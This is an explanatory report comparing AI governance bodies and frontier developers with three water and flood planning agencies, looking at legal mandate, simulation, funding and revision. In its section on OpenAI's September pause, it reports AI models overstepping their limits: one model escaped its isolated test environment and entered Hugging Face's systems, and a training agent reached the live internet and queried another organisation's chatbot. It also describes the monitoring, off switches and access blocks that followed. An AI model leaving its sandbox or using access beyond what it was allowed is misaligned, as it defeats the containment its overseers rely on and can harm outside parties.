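# AI governance bodies compared with the agencies behind successful water and flood plans

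## The three water agencies, the AI bodies and the four conditions compared

Decision making under deep uncertainty is a branch of decision science for planners who must act even though experts cannot agree on the odds. Writers often cite three public agencies that plan this way: the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the big dams on the Colorado River; Louisiana's Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority (CPRA); and England's Environment Agency, which manages flood risk along the Thames Estuary. All three use computer models to compare plans across different possible futures and revisit their plans as evidence comes in. Other features of the agencies, such as a legal duty to plan and money for planning, owe little to these methods.

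People who govern artificial intelligence work under a similar handicap. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published when the UK government set up its AI testing institute, described progress in AI as unpredictable and the existence of some of its risks as contentious. Whether the bodies that test, standardise, regulate or build AI could plan as the water agencies do depends partly on whether they meet the same conditions. It also depends on whether those conditions made the water plans work, which is not obvious.

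The word "model" has two almost unrelated meanings here. A *simulation model* is a computer program that takes a policy and a possible future and returns the outcome. An *AI model* is an AI system, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude.

### Planning without agreed odds

The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix to the draft environmental study for new Colorado River rules, explains the trouble with ordinary risk analysis. (DMDU is the usual abbreviation for the field.) The analyst feeds many sequences of river flow into a simulation model and counts the share in which a reservoir drops below some critical level. The result looks like a probability, but it depends heavily on which sequences the analyst used. The analyst might assume that the coming decades will resemble the last thirty years, or that the river will keep shrinking at its current pace.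 Hydrologists expect a drier river but do not know how much drier or how soon, and they have no agreed way to say how likely either assumption is.

Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities of the futures that matter, or on how actions lead to outcomes. Reclamation's appendix is mainly about the probabilities. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (Smith, Zagona and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader definition that also includes conflicting goals and decisions with unpredictable results. The broader definition fits AI better, since people disagree about what a given AI rule would do as well as about what will happen.

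A school that plans a summer fair months ahead has the same problem in miniature. The committee cannot agree on how likely rain is. It can use the open field, hire a marquee or book the hall, and it has a rough idea of the takings in each kind of weather (the figures are invented):

| | Dry day | Showers | Storm | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | £1,000 | £300 | £0 | £500 |
| Marquee | £800 | £700 | £200 | £300 |
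| Hall | £500 | £500 | £500 | £500 |

*Robustness* is how well a plan does across many different futures. Planners often measure it as the share of futures in which the plan meets a stated goal. Someone has to choose that goal, and the choice can determine which plan ranks highest. Suppose the school needs £400 for a class trip. The hall raises enough in all three kinds of weather, the marquee in two and the field in one, so the hall is the most robust choice. If the trip costs £600, the hall never raises enough and the marquee is the most robust.

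Reclamation builds its goals from four parts: a quantity to track, a threshold, a preferred direction and a frequency. One goal is to keep Lake Powell's water level above 3,500 feet in every month of the simulation. The robustness of a set of rules is the percentage of simulated futures in which the lake stays above that level. This percentage depends on which futures the analysts include, so Reclamation uses it to rank plans, not to estimate their chance of success.

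*Regret* is the gap, in a given future, between a plan's result and the result of the best plan for that future. On a dry day the hall has a regret of £500, because the field would have earned £1,000. If V(p, f) stands for the value of plan p in future f, then:

regret(p, f) = (the highest V(q, f) that any available plan q achieves) − V(p, f)

The minimax regret rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the marquee, which never falls more than £300 short of the best choice. Both measures are attractive because nobody has to estimate the probability of rain to use them. But they recommend different plans with the £400 goal, so "robust" and "low-regret" don't mean the same thing.

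The committee could also plan for the field, pay a small deposit on the marquee, and agree to confirm the hire if Thursday's forecast shows rain. This is an *adaptive pathway*, a planned sequence of actions in which planners take later steps only when monitoring shows a need for them. The rainy forecast is the *trigger*, a measured value, set in advance, at which the planners must review or change the plan. The deposit is the cost of keeping the later step open.

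RAND's *Water Planning For the Uncertain Future*, a guide that the US research organisation prepared with Reclamation, has the same elements under other names: investments to make soon, "signposts" to monitor, and investments to put off. The aim is to avoid expensive and irreversible choices, such as a new water supply that turns out to be unnecessary. A signpost is weaker than a trigger, though, because planners can see one and still do nothing.

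### The three agencies and their plans

The Bureau of Reclamation, part of the US Department of the Interior, operates Glen Canyon Dam and Hoover Dam, which hold back Lake Powell and Lake Mead. Its plan is a set of rules for how much water it releases from Powell down to Mead, and for when Arizona, California and Nevada get less than their normal 7.5 million acre-feet a year. (An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot and is about 1,230 cubic metres.) Some 40 million people in seven US states and Mexico depend on the Colorado River, as do 30 tribes and about 5.5 million acres of farmland. The last full set of rules dates from 2007 and runs out in 2026. In August 2026 the department replaced it with the *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026), which sets outer limits for 2027 to 2036. Officials expect to issue detailed guidelines within those limits every two years.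 Under the first guidelines, which the Interior Department (2026) announced on August 21, the three states lose 1.25 million acre-feet in each of the next two years.

The Bureau of Reclamation ran its draft simulations for the Colorado plan to the end of 2060. According to its *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), it wanted the rules to last about twenty years, like those of 2007, but settled for a ten-year framework because the seven states could not agree. The agency had been trying out these planning methods since a 2012 study of the basin's supply and demand. The environmental study for the new rules was the first time it used them in an actual decision across the whole basin and for many resources at once.

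CPRA is a state agency that Louisiana's legislature created after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005 to coordinate local, state and federal work on the coast. In its Coastal Master Plan, CPRA selects projects to reduce flooding from storm surge and slow the loss of land. *Louisiana's Coastal Master Plan* describes a 50-year outlook and a preference for projects that are effective under a range of future conditions. The agency also tells coastal residents bluntly that the state cannot bring back the coast of the twentieth century, or even keep the one it has now, and that some communities have already had to move. CPRA has produced four plans since 2005 and is working on a fifth, for 2029.

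The Environment Agency is the public body responsible for managing flood risk from England's main rivers and the sea. With its partners it wrote the Thames Estuary 2100 Plan, which sets out how to protect London and the rest of the tidal Thames until 2100 as the sea rises and the existing defences age. The plan divides the estuary into 23 "policy units", and the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) links to a page on managing flood risk in each one, so residents and local councils can look up their own stretch of river. The agency published the first plan in 2012 and has since replaced it. In August 2026 it added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review.

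The three plans differ in kind. Reclamation's is a set of rules for existing dams, CPRA's is a building programme, and the Environment Agency's is closer to a long schedule of defences to maintain, raise or replace. "Successful" therefore needs a definition that can apply to all three. Here it means that the agency did the analysis, officials adopted a plan that drew on it, and people then acted on the plan. This is a weaker standard than proof of good outcomes. On the Colorado, the Interior Department concedes that two decades of action failed to stop the reservoirs from falling.

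### Four kinds of AI body

*Safety institutes* are government teams that test advanced AI models. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its founding paper tasked it with evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and the public. The paper also stated that the institute is not a regulator and is not responsible for decisions to release AI models.

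The American counterpart has had three names. It started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) describes the muddled results. By October 12, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its documents use "SI" for the commercial systems that others still call AI. According to NIST's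 *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests for demonstrable dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

*Standards bodies* write down how to do things properly, such as testing an AI model or managing the risks of the AI a company uses. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US government's measurement agency and CAISI's parent agency. ISO and IEC publish international standards, including joint ones on AI, and CEN and CENELEC write European standards to support the European Union's AI Act. A company can generally ignore a standard unless a law or a customer requires it.

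*Regulators* have legal powers over companies. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. In the United States, the nearest equivalents are states with laws on frontier AI, the most capable models. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish safety rules and report serious incidents.

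*Frontier developers* are the companies that train those models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many of them publish a *safety framework*, a set of rules for testing their models and deciding when to hold one back. The US government has so far relied on their goodwill. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

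### Four questions that documents can answer

Accounts of why the water agencies plan well repeatedly cite four conditions: a legal mandate, simulation models, stable funding and a fixed cycle of revision. These are vague enough that almost any organisation could claim to meet them, so they are more useful as questions that a reader can answer by checking a statute, a budget or a technical appendix. Such documents show what officials must or may do but not whether they do it, so a condition's absence from them is more informative than its presence.

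1. Must the body plan, and can it act? A *mandate* is the legal duty to plan, together with the legal power to carry the plan out or make others do so. It takes both halves. A government institute may have orders to study a danger and no power to stop anyone from creating it. A company can cancel its own product launch tomorrow, even if no law obliges it to plan for anything.

2. Can it simulate what a policy would do? Reclamation can take a rule for releasing water, run it through a ten-year drought and read off the level of Lake Powell. Testing whether an AI model can help someone build a weapon is valuable, but it is a different exercise. It measures the AI model. It does not show how the world would go if a government restricted such models, or left them alone.

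3. Who can cut its money, and how soon? The size of a budget matters, but a planner with a 50-year horizon also needs to know who can take the money away: a legislature at the next annual vote, a minister in the middle of the year, investors after a bad quarter, or nobody until a dedicated fund runs dry.

4. Who reopens the plan, and when? A *revision cycle* is the rule that fixes the date, the people responsible and the evidence they must consider. Louisiana's legislature requires CPRA to update its plan at regular intervals, whether or not the agency feels like it. A developer that can rewrite its safety framework on any afternoon may revise it more often than CPRA revises its plan, and still have no cycle.

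## Legal mandate: who must plan and who can compel

The power half of a mandate can be either a power to compel others or direct control of an asset. Suppose the governors of the school with the summer fair tell the head teacher to write a plan for rain. The head now has a duty to plan. The head also has a power to compel others if the head can order every class to move its stall indoors. Keeping the key to the hall gives the head direct control, because the head can open the door without anyone else's agreement.

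A duty to plan, a power to compel and direct control should be distinguished because a body can easily have one without the others. A duty to plan may produce only a document. A power to compel depends on whether officials are willing to use it and judges are willing to uphold it. Direct control is more dependable, but it covers only what the planner itself runs.

| Body | Duty to plan | Power to compel others | Direct control |
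|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Reclamation and Interior Secretary | Yes, in federal law | Strong in the Lower Basin, weak in the Upper Basin | The dams |
| CPRA | Yes, in state law | Little | The projects it builds |
| Environment Agency | A national flood strategy, but no law names the Thames plan | Some, over riverside owners | The Thames Barrier and other defences, about 12% of the total |
| AISI | Tasks from ministers | None | None |
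| CAISSI | Tasks from the executive branch | None | None |
| EU AI Office | To supervise companies, not to write a plan | Information, access, fines, withdrawal from the EU market | None |
| California and New York | Falls on the developers | Publication, incident reports, fines | None |

"Direct control" in the last column means control of the thing that causes or prevents the harm. For the AI bodies, that would be the AI models, which private companies have. The table leaves out standards bodies because they can neither compel a company nor control an AI model.

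### The Colorado River: seven states and no deal

In 1922 negotiators for the seven basin states divided the Colorado River between an Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and a Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). Each basin got 7.5 million acre-feet a year, based on an average inflow of 18 million, according to The Fence Post's *Feds plot new plan for the Colorado River's next 10 years*. The science magazine Eos (2026) reports that the flow in this century has been about 20% lower than in the last one, so the river often carries less water than the states have rights to.

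In 1968, Congress gave the Interior Secretary a duty to plan. The Colorado River Basin Project Act required the Secretary to adopt criteria for running the reservoirs over the long term and to report every year on how the department was applying them. The Secretary must also decide each year whether the Lower Basin gets its normal water supply, more, or less.

The Secretary of the Interior has strong power to compel water cuts on the lower Colorado River, but much weaker power upstream. The Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026), the legal document behind the August decision, traces the Secretary's special role on the lower river to a 1928 act of Congress and the Supreme Court's 1963 ruling in Arizona v. California. Under the 1928 act, anyone who takes water from the lower river needs a contract with the Secretary, who can deliver less in a shortage. Upstream, farmers and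 cities mostly hold their water rights under state law. Interior does not have the same authority there, according to ABC News' *Federal government orders steep Colorado River water cuts* (2026), so it asks those states for help.

Reclamation also controls the gates of the dams, so it could act in spring 2026, after the thinnest snowpack on record, without waiting for the seven states to agree. It cut the year's release from Lake Powell by about 1.5 million acre-feet, to 6 million, and decided to send the lake an extra 660,000 to one million acre-feet from Flaming Gorge, an upstream reservoir. But the agency can only release water that has reached its reservoirs. Once Lake Powell falls below 3,490 feet, Glen Canyon Dam generates no electricity, and water can leave only through outlet pipes that engineers are reluctant to rely on for long. In August the lake stood at about 3,520 feet, a record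 low.

Reclamation formally began work on the new rules in June 2023 and spent two and a half years developing options with states, tribes and conservation groups. When it published a draft study in January 2026, it named no preferred option so that the states could keep negotiating. On February 14 the states missed a deadline for the second time, according to the Associated Press' *States reliant on Colorado River fail to meet the latest deadline* (2026). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum called all seven governors together several times, which the department describes as a first in modern history, but they still could not agree.

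The dispute was about who should bear the shortage. The Lower Basin wanted mandatory cuts in all seven states, but Upper Basin negotiators replied that their water users already go short whenever the snow is poor. The two sides have long disagreed about the 1922 compact, which forbids the upper states to deplete the flow to the Lower Basin below 75 million acre-feet in any ten years. The lower states read this as a promise to deliver the water, while the upper states think they promised only not to use too much themselves and would not be in breach if a warmer climate caused the shortfall. Ten years of releases at the 2026 level would total only 60 million acre-feet. Snider (2026) expected a lawsuit over the compact to go quickly to the Supreme Court, in *Interior advances Colorado River plan with ‘draconian’ cuts for Arizona*.

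### What Interior decided on August 21

Interior could not wait for a deal, because new operations had to begin on October 1. The two-year guidelines that Burgum signed on August 21 cut the Lower Basin's normal supply by a sixth, or 1.25 million acre-feet a year. If the three states follow their own sharing agreement, Arizona gives up 760,000 acre-feet a year, California 440,000 and Nevada 50,000, according to the Interior Department. That is about 27% of Arizona's normal share, 10% of California's and 17% of Nevada's. The guidelines also provide for the states to save and store at least another 700,000 acre-feet over the two years. Reclamation will adjust its releases to try to keep Lake Powell at or above 3,510 feet. The four Upper Basin states face no compulsory cuts.

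Interior ordered the three Lower Basin states to do roughly what they had already proposed. In May they had offered to save more than 3.2 million acre-feet through 2028, according to the Colorado River Board of California's *Lower Basin States Advance Plan to Deliver More Than 3.2 Million Acre-Feet* (2026). Two years of cuts at 1.25 million acre-feet a year, plus the extra 700,000, come to 3.2 million.

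The order still mattered because the Secretary will divide any cut under existing law if the three states cannot agree on how to share it. The ten-year framework allows for Lower Basin cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year, and existing law reduces Arizona's supply first. A state that knows what it will get if talks fail has a good reason to offer something better. The near-empty reservoirs were also a good reason, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

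Reactions depended heavily on geography. The Upper Basin governors, whose states the decision spared, had already said they were "encouraged" by the July version, which also spared them. California's river commissioner, JB Hamby, called the decision "a bridge, not a permanent solution". Axios' *Feds announce Colorado River cuts for Arizona* (2026) reports that Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, said the state had avoided disastrous federal cuts, though its share of the reduction still needed a vote in the state legislature. The Gila River Indian Community, a tribe in Arizona, objected that Interior had neglected its legal responsibilities to tribes. The Central Arizona Project, which carries river water to Phoenix and Tucson, supported the two-year terms. However, its *Record of Decision and Operating Guidelines underscore need for 3-state deal* called the framework for the years after 2028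 unlawful.

Nevada sued on August 24. It had agreed to a cut of 50,000 acre-feet, so its main worry is what Interior could do later. Under the framework's deepest cuts, the state could lose 213,556 of its 300,000 acre-feet a year, according to a statement from the governor's office, *Nevada Files Lawsuit Against Department of the Interior over Colorado River Operations* (Galang, 2026). That would leave less than 86,500 for an area that used nearly 212,500 in 2024. Nevada also complains that Interior estimated the losses to farming and river recreation but ignored southern Nevada's $180 billion economy. Arizona joined the legal challenge in October, according to *Drawing a line in the sand* (Heath, 2026).

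Interior says the assumptions in its simulations do not commit it to any particular split. That may be true, but the extent of the Secretary's power remains unsettled. Basic Coordination, one option in Reclamation's study, contained only steps that the agency thought it could take without new agreements among water users. It included cuts of up to 1.48 million acre-feet a year, counting an assumed share for Mexico. On the same basis, cuts in the simulations of Interior's chosen option reached 3.6 million. Interior has thus claimed room to go well beyond its own most cautious option. The larger cuts are not necessarily illegal, but the courts may have to decide whether Interior can impose them.

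The limits of the Secretary's power also affected the content of the plan. Reclamation had studied two options in which both basins contributed water, but under the framework Interior adopted, the Upper Basin contributes voluntarily, and at most 200,000 acre-feet a year. The compulsory cuts therefore cover almost exactly the water users over whom the Secretary has authority, a limit that the hydrology does not require.

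Douglas Kenney, a water policy specialist at the University of Colorado Boulder, told Eos that the framework was well reasoned but doubted that Reclamation could enforce it. He thought a real solution would probably mean permanently taking a lot of farmland out of production, which isn't a water agency's job. So even Reclamation, the best equipped of the three water agencies, has a mandate that covers only part of its problem.

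### Louisiana: a duty to plan with a vote at the end

Title 49 of Louisiana's Revised Statutes sets out CPRA's duty to plan for the coast. CPRA's board must write a master plan and submit it to the legislature. In 2025 legislators created a similar duty in Title 38 for land outside the coastal zone. The 2025 law left CPRA's coastal duty in place, and it shows how detailed a duty to plan can be.

The Louisiana State Legislature's *Master and annual plans; development; priorities* requires a state board to hold at least three public hearings in different places before it submits a plan. The plan must list the projects, what each state agency must do to carry them out, a schedule and an estimated cost. Where feasible, the board must also give the scientific, economic and social reasons for choosing each project. Before recommending a project, the board must state in writing who will benefit,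 who will pay to maintain it and who will check that it works.

The plan then goes to four legislative committees, two in each house. Legislators can approve or reject it by a majority vote in both houses, and if they reject it they must explain why. If they do nothing for sixty days, the board must go ahead with the plan, so they can't block it by avoiding a decision. Once the plan is in force, the board can't add or drop a project without going through the same process again.

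None of this gives a planner much power over outsiders. CPRA's main strength is that it can build levees, marshes and barrier islands, but it can't order the US Army Corps of Engineers to issue a permit for work in wetlands or navigable water. CPRA has a more detailed duty to plan than Reclamation but less power over anyone who refuses to cooperate.

### The Thames: 12% of the defences

The Environment Agency has to rely on others more than either American agency does. It owns just 12% of the flood defences in the Thames Estuary, according to Julia Brown, who chaired the Thames Estuary Advisory Group when the agency published its revised plan in May 2023. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* press release, which includes Brown's figure, stresses that councils, landowners and others have to do their part. Julie Foley, the agency's director of flood risk strategy, said in the release that the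 agency could not deliver the plan alone.

Under the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, the Environment Agency and the other owners of flood defences must raise the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier in inner London by 2050. This is 15 years earlier than in the 2012 plan, because the sea is rising faster than planners then expected. Local councils are supposed to include "riverside strategies" in their planning policies by 2030, so that developers leave room for higher walls. The Flood and Water Management Act 2010 requires the agency to produce a national flood strategy, but no act requires the Thames plan by name.

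The Environment Agency resembles an AI institute in that it owns little and has to persuade everyone else. The 12% figure overstates the resemblance, partly because it counts defences without weighing their importance. The agency runs the Thames Barrier, the row of gates that closes the river to storm surges and should protect London until about 2070. No AI institute operates anything comparable.

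The agency also does not depend on goodwill alone. Flood laws dating back to 1879 require riverside owners in much of London to keep their walls up to a set standard, and the agency can enforce this even when an owner would rather spend the money on something else. AISI has no comparable power over developers. The EU AI Office is a closer comparison because it, too, doesn't own what it oversees but can impose costs on those who do. However, a developer may be able to move its work to another country, an option the owner of a river wall does not have.

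### AISI and the 17 days

AISI can ask a company for early access to a new AI model, but it has no legal power to compel access and depends on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Changing this would take an act of Parliament.

For almost three years the arrangement worked fairly well. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in AI models before release and with recruiting skilled engineers into government for less than they could earn in industry. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. Voluntary access also arguably has advantages over compulsion, since a company that invites testers in may show them more than one that hands over the legal minimum.

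In September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new AI models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, Politico reported on September 24. AISI regained access after 17 days. Even a wait that short can use up the time available for testing before release, and AISI had no legal way to shorten it. It is worrying that access could be interrupted so easily. Because AISI had no legal right to it, nobody had to repeal a British law or win a court case first.

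A British statute might not have prevented this. Parliament could make access for AISI a condition of selling an AI model in the UK, but a company might then have to choose between British law and a request from its own government. Some companies might delay their British launches. But the UK would at least have had some bargaining power. The Lower Basin states had a similar reason to take Interior seriously, because they knew what it could do if they left the negotiations.

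Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather AISI depended less on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of independent AI testers, using Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Government buyers could then demand tests from accredited firms. They admit that this would go beyond AISI's present remit and need a deliberate political decision. It would also give AISI some influence over companies, but only those that sell to the British government.

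### CAISSI's missing director and its line to the White House

The American center can't compel access either, and it had trouble keeping a director in 2026. A new director took the job in April and lost it within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the parent agency, has been acting director since then, ABC News reported in November. The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI, whose models the center might test, had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

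Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, said that officials at the center were also asked to report informally to a White House office, but they gave few details. Critics worry that the administration could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement, but said that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers.

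The White House link is defensible because a testing center with no legal powers needs someone powerful, such as the president, to act on its results. Political control is also normal in the water cases. For example, Burgum, who signed the Colorado guidelines, is a political appointee.

But Burgum had to work in public. The timeline in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations* shows that Reclamation published a draft study, received 18,127 comments (most of them form letters) and released a final study before Interior decided anything. The Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* are a "final agency action", a legal term for a decision that opponents can generally challenge in court. Nevada did so within three days. If a White House official asks CAISSI to tone down a report that nobody outside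 has seen, outsiders have no published draft to compare it with and probably nothing to sue over. The halt to publication is more troubling than the reporting line, because with published results outsiders could at least check whether the link to the White House was doing any harm.

The same Associated Press report contrasts CAISSI with the US road safety agency, whose researchers crash cars with dummies inside, publish the data and set national safety standards. CAISSI's tests resemble the crash tests, but the center has stopped publishing and has no power to set binding standards.

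### What the EU AI Office can demand, fine or stop

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of any AI body in this comparison. The AI Act puts the main duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. These companies must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, among other things. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is in this category. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

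The European Commission enforces these rules through the AI Office, and its powers build on one another:

- Under Article 91 it can demand documents and other information from a provider.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate an AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code. It can do this if the documents don't settle whether the company is complying, or to investigate systemic risks.
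- Under Article 93 it can tell the company to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the AI model.
- Under Article 101 it can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can fine a company that ignores a demand under Article 93, even though the Act calls the demand a "request". It can also fine a company that supplies false information or refuses access, for example by shutting out the AI Office during a formal evaluation. AISI, by contrast, could do nothing when it lost its access for 17 days.

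The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose AI models until August 2, 2026. It is too early to say how boldly it will use this power, particularly against large American companies that can seek their government's support. Companies can also challenge fines before the EU's Court of Justice.

The AI Office's authority has a geographical limit, much like Interior's on the Colorado. The Commission can keep an AI model off the European market, but it can't stop a company from training the model in California or using it there for its own research. Withdrawing the model from Europe may not help if the danger comes from how its developer uses it internally.

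The AI Office must supervise companies and help draw up codes of practice. Unlike Reclamation and CPRA, it has no duty under the Act to compare policies across possible futures and adopt a plan that would work in most of them. Although the Office has more power than CPRA to compel outsiders, it is less obliged to plan what it will require of them over the next twenty years.

### California and New York: publish, report, pay

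California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of such models. The European power to withdraw a product does not cover internal use.

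California law gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is a modest sum for a company with revenue in the billions, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

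New York's RAISE Act is similar but takes effect only on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident. The act creates an office to oversee them inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither California nor New York requires a developer to get approval before it releases an AI model. Both laws let the company decide how much risk is acceptable and what to do about it. If a developer writes a weak framework and follows it, the attorney general may have little to object to. Developers must publish their choices, but legislators don't vote on them, whereas Louisiana's board must defend its choices at public hearings and then before legislators who can reject them.

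## Frontier developers: control of the system without a public mandate

California and New York leave the hardest choices about risk to the developers, who are also the only ones able to carry out most of them. Like Reclamation on the Colorado, a frontier developer has the controls, the operating data and the engineers who understand them. It can stop a training run about as directly as Reclamation can cut the flow through Glen Canyon Dam. But the law also requires Reclamation to plan for the river, while no legislature in this comparison has required a developer to plan for anything beyond the risks of its own AI models.

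### What a developer can start, stop and hold back

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides the life of an AI model into research, use by staff and release to the public. A developer has different powers at each stage.

During research, the developer decides whether to begin a training run, how big to make it and when to stop. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the latest AI models it meant to release. It was also delaying its largest planned run until smaller ones provided more evidence that the model behaved as intended. No public AI body could have ordered either step.

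Once a model leaves the research environment, the developer chooses which employees can use it and what it can access. At OpenAI, a model at this stage can use the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who tried out a model for long tasks ran into new kinds of failure. OpenAI cut off access, wrote new tests, improved the training and then restored limited access. California's reporting rules cover internal use, but state officials could not have switched the model off.

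A developer can hold a model back, sell it to everyone or offer parts of it to selected customers. On September 1, OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. The rating means Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI defined the category, ran the tests, gave the rating and chose the safeguards. It also reserves some of its strongest cybersecurity and biology tools for experts it has vetted. Among the public bodies covered here, the European Commission comes closest to having these powers because it can order a company to withdraw an AI model from the European market.

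The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the final say within the company to the chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group. According to 日本時事新聞, a model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the advisory group may check the decision. A safety committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, oversees the process.

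OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties, including those under the EU AI Act. According to the framework, OpenAI uses a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, for its own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go further than the law requires. So OpenAI wrote some of the most important rules for itself and can change them.

Reclamation runs both of the big dams on the Colorado, but each developer runs only its own AI models. If OpenAI stops training, Google and Anthropic can carry on. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that in October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed for slowing down together. The article said agreement among all the frontier developers was likely to be difficult.

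### The pause of September 20 to October 1

OpenAI was already worried when it stopped work in September. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, an AI model had left its isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called this a "warning shot", and it was one of the reasons for the two-week interruption the company announced in August.

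On September 20 an AI agent was practising online search in training. It should have used a stored copy of the web, but it reached the real internet and sent questions to another organisation's chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Staff stopped the run after about two and a half hours.

After stopping the run in question, OpenAI halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable AI models, and any use of them with tools such as a web browser, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI said that its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The safety case no longer held once that assumption failed.

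OpenAI set two conditions for starting again. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. The pause ended on October 1.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI borrowed the idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and admitted that it would be hard to make the argument as rigorous for AI. OpenAI also only had to satisfy itself, whereas the operator of a nuclear plant has to satisfy a public regulator.

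OpenAI afterwards added two independent layers of blocks on internet access. In October it announced that it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). Its strongest AI models now continually test the barriers around the research systems.

OpenAI also described a central off switch in its *Control Room*. Once someone decides to stop a research job, the system halts the AI model's output within 35 seconds. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if the researcher forgot to include a way to stop the program. The output also stops if Control Room fails.

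Those 35 seconds and the two and a half hours in September are not fairly comparable, because the Control Room figure covers only the time after someone has made the decision, while the September figure includes working out what had happened. The faster switch is useful once people have decided to use it.

Outsiders helped respond to the July incident. The security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports. OpenAI also uses outside testers before it releases its most capable models. These outsiders can embarrass the company and may well change its mind, but they have no vote on its decisions. No public body in this comparison could have ordered the September pause, extended it or refused permission to restart.

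It is not obvious that anyone outside OpenAI should have had a say in the decision to stop. A dam operator should be able to close a gate in an emergency without first holding a public hearing, and Reclamation cut the releases from Lake Powell in spring 2026 without the agreement of the seven states. It is more reasonable to expect outside influence over the restart and over the standing rules about when to stop. Reclamation's engineers operate the dams under guidelines that went through public comment and that Nevada and Arizona are now fighting in court. OpenAI adopted the framework its engineers work under and also decided when they had met the conditions for restarting.

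### Trustees, founders and a "morally binding" promise

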